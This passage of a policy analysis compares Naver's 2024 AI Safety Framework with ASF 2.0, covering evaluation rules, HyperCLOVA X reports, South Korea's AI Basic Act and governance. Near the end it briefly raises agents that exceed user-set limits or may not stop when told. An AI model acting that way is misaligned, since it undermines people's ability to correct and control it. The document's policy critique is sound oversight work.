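The framework is weaker on public reporting. Naver published it, but does not commit to publishing the results of its evaluations or to alerting the authorities if a model proves dangerous. Stelling and colleagues give the framework zero for sharing results. It also includes no arrangement for giving the South Korean government the more detailed information that signatories were supposed to share with trusted parties.

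The promise on outside assessment is harder to judge, because Naver promised only to explain the role of any outside assessors, not to appoint them, and a reader of the 2024 text cannot tell whether it had any. Naver mentions partnerships with Seoul National University and KAIST, a science and technology university, but gives neither a role in testing its models or checking its compliance. Stelling and colleagues award 10% for external audit, based on a general statement about working with external stakeholders.

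## What has Naver done under the framework, and what did ASF 2.0 change?

Naver has released new HyperCLOVA X models since June 2024. The main text of two technical reports on these models describes safety training but gives no results from evaluations under the framework. ASF 2.0 shifts the focus from models to finished services. It replaces the two named risks with a grid of possible harms, and its English text no longer has a rule that forbids deployment.

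### Looking for the 2024 framework in use

If HyperCLOVA X counted as frontier AI throughout, the three-month cycle required eight evaluations between the publication of the framework and the publication of ASF 2.0. Technical reports are a natural place to mention these evaluations, because they explain how developers built and tested a model.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) presents the first model that Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X team designed for step-by-step reasoning. The team lists data filtering and red-teaming among its safety measures. The team also used a language model to score example answers for helpfulness and safety, and discarded those with low scores. But the main text doesn't state how many attacks the red team tried or how often the model gave a harmful answer. The nine Korean benchmarks in the main results measure knowledge, language and the ability to follow instructions.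 The team warns that the harmlessness of the model's text "cannot be fully guaranteed".

The same team's report on a later model, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), has the same gap. To make the model's answers less harmful, the team used a standard method in which people or other AI models rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the main model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. The report's main results cover 21 benchmarks for text, images and computer tasks, none of which measures whether this training made the model safer.

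Some of these benchmarks measure abilities that matter for loss of control. The team trained the model to act as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. On Terminal-Bench 1.0, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, the Naver model succeeded 21.8% of the time, about twice the rate of two models of similar size. The report includes no test of whether a model that can operate a computer stays within its instructions, though one would be worthwhile.

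Naver also released this model's weights, so anyone who accepts the licence can download and run it. The lowest-risk outcome in the 2024 matrix is to deploy a system and then monitor it. Naver cannot monitor or recall copies on other people's computers. This made the decision before release unusually important, yet the team does not mention the matrix or a rating. It refers to Naver's AI ethics guidelines instead, as the main text of the 2025 report does.

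These gaps don't show that Naver ran no tests. The framework never committed Naver to publishing results, and a developer has good reason to keep the details of a biochemical test private. But Naver could have published an evaluation's date and general outcome without helping an attacker, and it had published safety results before the framework came out. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*, the first HyperCLOVA X technical report included a comparison of harmlessness in which Naver's model scored highest.

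The quarterly evaluations may also have lapsed under the framework's definitions. In the 2026 report, the team compares its model with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which it describes as larger, more capable and "widely regarded as strong frontier models". Naver's model beat Qwen3 in all six comparisons on simulated customer service but scored below GPT-5.1 in five of them. Naver could argue that the gap with GPT-5.1 shows its model was no longer a frontier model, though the results against Qwen3 would weaken that argument.

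In December 2024, Naver lawyer Park Woo-cheol presented CHEC at the United Nations in Geneva, where Naver also introduced the framework as a new policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*. Naver also says it advised the UN on an AI safety report and contributed to a safety benchmark at MLCommons, an industry consortium. These activities are evidence of interest in AI safety, but Naver could have done all of them without evaluating a model under the framework.

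### Why Naver rewrote the framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the new version. The first is "On-Service AI", Naver's strategy of building AI into its existing products. Naver has launched AI Briefing, AI Tab and a shopping agent, and plans agents for other fields. The same model can pose different risks in different products, so Naver argues that it must assess each product as well as the model. For example, a false statement about a medicine could injure someone, while one about a jacket's colour is a nuisance.

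The second reason is that Naver's products increasingly combine several models, some of them from other companies. Naver writes that in 2024 a generative AI service typically sent every request to one large model. A combination can fail even if each model works well alone. For example, one model might remove a warning when it shortens another's answer. The 2024 scale also worked poorly for these combinations, because Naver may not know how much computing another company used to train its model.

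Naver's third reason is South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026. One of the new matrix's main categories comes from this law.

### What the AI Basic Act covers

The Act defines high-impact AI as AI that may seriously affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and that is used in certain fields, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. A program that screens job applicants could therefore qualify. Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. Under the Act, they should also try to assess its effects on basic rights in advance.

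The Act separately requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Its enforcement decree limits this duty to systems whose training used at least 10²⁶ calculations.

The two HyperCLOVA X models almost certainly fall below that limit. A common estimate of training compute is

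6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. The 2026 model has about 32 billion parameters, and its first training stage used 6 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, or just over 1% of the limit. The later stages add to this, but they would have to use more than 80 times as much computing as the first to reach it. Naver has not disclosed the size of the 2025 model. With the 7 trillion tokens of its first two stages, it would need about 2.4 trillion parameters to reach the limit, and the team compares it with models of 14 to 32 billion that it considers similar in size.

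The sixfold rule in the 2024 framework could apply to models of this size because it compared a new model with Naver's earlier ones, whereas the Act uses an absolute limit. If ASF 2.0 has replaced the sixfold rule, a sixfold increase in the computing behind HyperCLOVA X would trigger neither a special evaluation at Naver nor the Act's duty for large models.

### How ASF 2.0 classifies risk

The first step is a grid of nine cells, which NAVER calls the AI Risk Taxonomy. One side lists those to protect: users, members of society and the AI service ecosystem. The other lists what to protect:

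- life and physical safety
- economic value
- freedom from unjust discrimination.

A service team uses the cells as prompts. For an AI summary of health information, the team would use the cell for "users" and "life and physical safety" to ask whether a mistake could make someone take the wrong dose. But Naver puts no examples in the cells and doesn't define the ecosystem, which presumably includes sellers and other businesses that depend on its services. One of the nine cells, for the physical safety of the ecosystem, is also hard to interpret because Naver's explanation of physical safety mentions only users and the public.

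In the second step, the AI Impact Assessment Matrix, Naver first asks whether a service belongs to a special domain (a field of high-impact AI under the Act) or to the general domain. It then considers the service's likely impact on the people and values in the grid and, for a service in the general domain, how broadly it is used.

| Service | Rating | Naver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assess the impact before launch and continue safety evaluations afterwards |
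| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use or high expected impact | Notable risk | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low risk | Establish safety measures, then respond to problems and improve after launch |

Naver does not define "high" impact, so the central judgement is as open to interpretation as the 2024 rating of the need for guardrails. Naver also seems to assume that broad use and high impact go together. The matrix gives a single outcome for services with broad use, and the accompanying text doesn't address widely used services that could do little harm.

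The third step is to manage the risks. Naver tests whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output, then decides whether the service meets its safety standards. Naver doesn't publish the standards or state what happens to a service that fails. After launch, it keeps testing and collects complaints and suggestions from users. It also promises clear notices where people could be harmed by mistaking AI output for something real.

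### An illustration: the shopping agent

The following assessment is invented. Suppose Naver's shopping agent compares products and can place an order with the user's permission. Shopping is not one of the Act's high-impact fields, so the agent belongs to the general domain.

The team next works through the grid. The agent might buy the wrong item or spend more than the user intended, which would harm the user's economic value. It might rank small sellers unfairly low, which would harm the ecosystem's economic value. It might recommend a recalled heater, which would endanger the user and anyone else in the home. It might also offer better prices to some groups of people than to others.

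Naver's matrix links broad use with "diverse purposes", which suggests that the agent's scope is narrow, since the millions of people who might use it would all do so for the same purpose. But the agent can spend money, so its impact could plausibly be high, and Naver treats any general service with a high expected impact as a notable risk. The team would therefore need safeguards before launch, perhaps a spending limit, a check for product recalls and a confirmation before each payment.

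If the team judged the impact to be low, it would still need some safeguards, but it would do less before launch and rely more on fixing problems afterward. Under the matrix, Naver would not have to withhold the agent in either case.

### CHEC 2.0 and the AI Safety Center

CHEC 2.0 applies these steps to individual services. It adds safety to the ethics consultation that Naver introduced in 2022 and covers a service from planning to evaluation after launch. Naver had promised in the closing pages of its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) to build the framework into CHEC, and did so with CHEC 2.0.

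The clearest example of the new process in use is AI Tab, which Naver unveiled in June. The company told Lee that it had reviewed AI Tab's safety at every stage from design to launch. That is more specific than anything in the two technical reports about the 2024 framework, though Lee doesn't report what the reviewers found or whether they changed the product.

ASF 2.0 assigns responsibility to three layers:

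1. The teams that run services and develop models follow the framework, with guidance from the AI Safety Center.
2. The AI Safety Center and the risk management working group support and manage this work under the chief corporate responsibility officer.
3. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decisions.

The AI Safety Center, created in March 2026, works only on safety, unlike the Future AI Center before it. It sits in the corporate responsibility part of the company, so it should have less reason to favour a launch. NAVER says the centre maintains its independence, but does not give it the power to stop a launch or take a disagreement directly to the board. The centre also advises the service teams, so it would be reviewing its own advice if it later judged their work. Companies that organise risk control in three lines usually make internal audit the third, partly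 to avoid this problem, but ASF 2.0 has no audit layer.

Naver is more open to outsiders in ASF 2.0. It plans to seek advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, and to work with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. It also says it regularly shares its activities and outcomes through publications such as the *NAVER AI Safety Progress Report*, but doesn't specify whether these outcomes include individual evaluation results.

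### What changed, and which version applies

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0, English text |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control and misuse | Nine combinations of people or groups and values to protect |
| Evaluation | Every three months, or at a sixfold rise in performance | Before launch and continuing afterwards, with no fixed interval |
| Special field | Biochemical materials as the only example | Fields of high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act |
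| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and evaluate afterwards |
| Working level | Future AI Center | Service teams and the AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board or its risk management committee |

The move from models to services is smaller than Naver suggests. In the Korean text of NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), "AI systems" already included services as well as models, and the cells of the matrix were labelled as levels of "AI service risk". The larger change is in the treatment of catastrophic risk. Naver writes that the new taxonomy builds on the misuse risks of the first version, but the English text of ASF 2.0 never mentions loss of control or biochemical weapons. The Act's list of high-impact fields doesn't include the development of dangerous chemicals either.

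Under the 2024 matrix, Naver had to withhold the general chatbot from the earlier example, which explains how to make a nerve agent, until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. ASF 2.0 treats the chatbot as a general service with a high expected impact, so Naver has to establish suitable safety measures before launch. The new matrix only requires Naver to have safeguards in place, while the 2024 rule also required them to work well enough. A cautious reviewer might still reach the same decision under both versions, especially if the chatbot failed its safety evaluation.

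It is unclear whether the 2024 framework's rules still apply. In August 2026 the framework was still on Naver's corporate site, which listed the AI Safety Center as its manager and gave no notice that a newer version had replaced it. ASF 2.0 does not expressly repeal it either. But Naver now calls the 2024 text a "Beta" and presents ASF 2.0 as the current form of the same framework, so the more natural reading is that ASF 2.0 replaces it. Naver could have settled the question by stating in ASF 2.0 whether the scale and the earlier matrix still apply to its models.

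The METR and SaferAI assessments discussed above predate July 2026, so they do not cover ASF 2.0. If SaferAI applied its criteria to the new English text alone, Naver would probably lose most of its high mark for evaluation frequency, because that text no longer includes the fixed interval or the link to model growth.

### Is a service-centred framework enough?

Naver bases its case for ASF 2.0 on where people encounter AI. Song Dae-seop, who leads its AI safety policy, told the AI Safety Seoul Forum on 8 July that the task now was to safely design and run services for tens of millions of people. Reviewing each service can catch problems that testing the model would miss, such as a shopping agent that spends too much. These harms are also far more likely in Naver's daily business than a chemical attack. The 2024 framework did little to address them, so the new version is probably an improvement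 for ordinary users.

This is a good reason to add service reviews, but it doesn't explain why Naver would drop explicit rules on catastrophic risk. Dangerous knowledge is in the model, and several services may use the same model. If each team assesses only its own product, all of them may assume someone else has checked what the model knows about chemistry. Naver partly addresses this by asking the AI Safety Center to examine safety from the model to the service, but doesn't state which dangers the center must look for in a model.

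Open weights are harder to fit into this approach. Someone who downloads *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* can use it without any Naver service, and so without Naver's user notices, complaint channels or later improvements. The last chance to prevent serious misuse is before Naver releases the weights, but the new matrix has no category for a model released without a service.

The omission of loss of control is also poorly timed. The closing pages of ASF 2.0 describe agents that reason and act on their own within limits the user sets, and Naver promises to examine risks it may need to define. An agent that exceeds those limits today would not meet Naver's 2024 definition of loss of control, which covers only far more severe outcomes. But as agents do more without supervision, it becomes more important to know whether people can still correct them. Naver could have kept the definition for severe cases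 and developed tests for its new agents, starting with whether they stop when a user tells them to.
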